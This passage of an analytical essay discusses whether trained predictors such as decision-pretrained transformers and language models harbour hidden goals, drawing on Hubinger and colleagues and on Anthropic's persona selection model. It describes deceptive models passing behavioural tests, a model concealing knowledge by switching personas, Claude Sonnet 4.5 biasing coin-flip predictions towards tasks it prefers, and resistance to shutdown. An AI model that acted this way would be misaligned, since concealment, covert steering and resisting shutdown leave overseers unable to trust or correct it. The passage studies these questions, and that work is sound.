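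The best reply to the reassuring view is that a hidden goal can appear even if training doesn't reward it. Training only has to find a network that predicts well, and such a network could have other properties that nobody selected for. Hubinger and colleagues accept that text predictors must be able to model long-term planning, and that understanding their own situation eventually helps them, for example in predicting text about AI systems. A DPT needs neither ability, since its inputs describe a bandit or a maze and contain nothing about its training. We would therefore learn very little about larger predictors even if researchers proved that a DPT had no hidden goals.

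The DPT does weaken the argument that a model which skilfully pursues reward in many unfamiliar tasks must contain an objective that it carries from task to task. The maze models that Fang and Rajan studied found rewards in new environments but showed no sign of comparing routes by a score. Skilful pursuit of reward is therefore weak evidence of a hidden goal. Good behaviour is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a deceptive model could pass any purely behavioural test.

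### Personas and what lies behind them

The most detailed recent version of the simulator view comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models learn to simulate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. As evidence, they cite experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. They think the training made a malicious character more probable. The same training didn't have this effect when the prompt explicitly asked for insecure code.

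They are unsure whether all of an assistant's agency comes from the persona. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation and only the characters have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the intermediate "router" view, later training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas, and this mechanism can serve a purpose that none of the personas has.

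An example from Marks and colleagues shows how this could work. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about them only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about the Olympics. If it switches, neither character lies, but the system still conceals information it has.

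None of the labellers a DPT could be simulating explores, but the DPT does, because its random draws switch between them. It is therefore a small counterexample to the idea that any goal-directed behaviour in a predictor must come from a character who behaves that way. It doesn't support the shoggoth view, since a few random draws are enough to explain the switching. Marks and colleagues also define agency more strictly, as having preferences about future states and reasoning about consequences, and nobody has shown that DPTs do either.

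One of their experiments bears on steering in language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result, so the model was predicting how the coin landed. In one version, heads meant a simple probability question and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the result that led to a task it preferred, while the base model it came from usually gave each side about 50%.

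This result fits the argument that predicting text gives a model no reason to steer outcomes, and it suggests that later training can bias predictions towards preferred outcomes. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network itself may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, it may have learned to expect events to go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into text attributed to other people. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations and covers only one pair of models. Bias is also unusually easy to see with a fair coin.

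The persona view may become less accurate as developers do more training after pretraining. Marks and colleagues expect this to create more opportunities for agency outside the persona, although they didn't find that their model predicted behaviour any worse during 2025, when such training increased greatly. A LessWrong commenter on *the persona selection model* pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which this kind of training starts to have a significant effect once it uses more computing power than pretraining.

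The DPT can't settle this question, because it starts from random weights and has no human characters to draw on. But the relabelling argument suggests an experiment, because reversing the labels separates their effect from the effect of prediction. Hubinger and colleagues propose a similar experiment for language models, reversing the reward for helpfulness to see whether the signs of agency change. If a model trained to be unhelpful resisted shutdown as much as a helpful one, the training process would be a more likely cause of the resistance than the particular reward.
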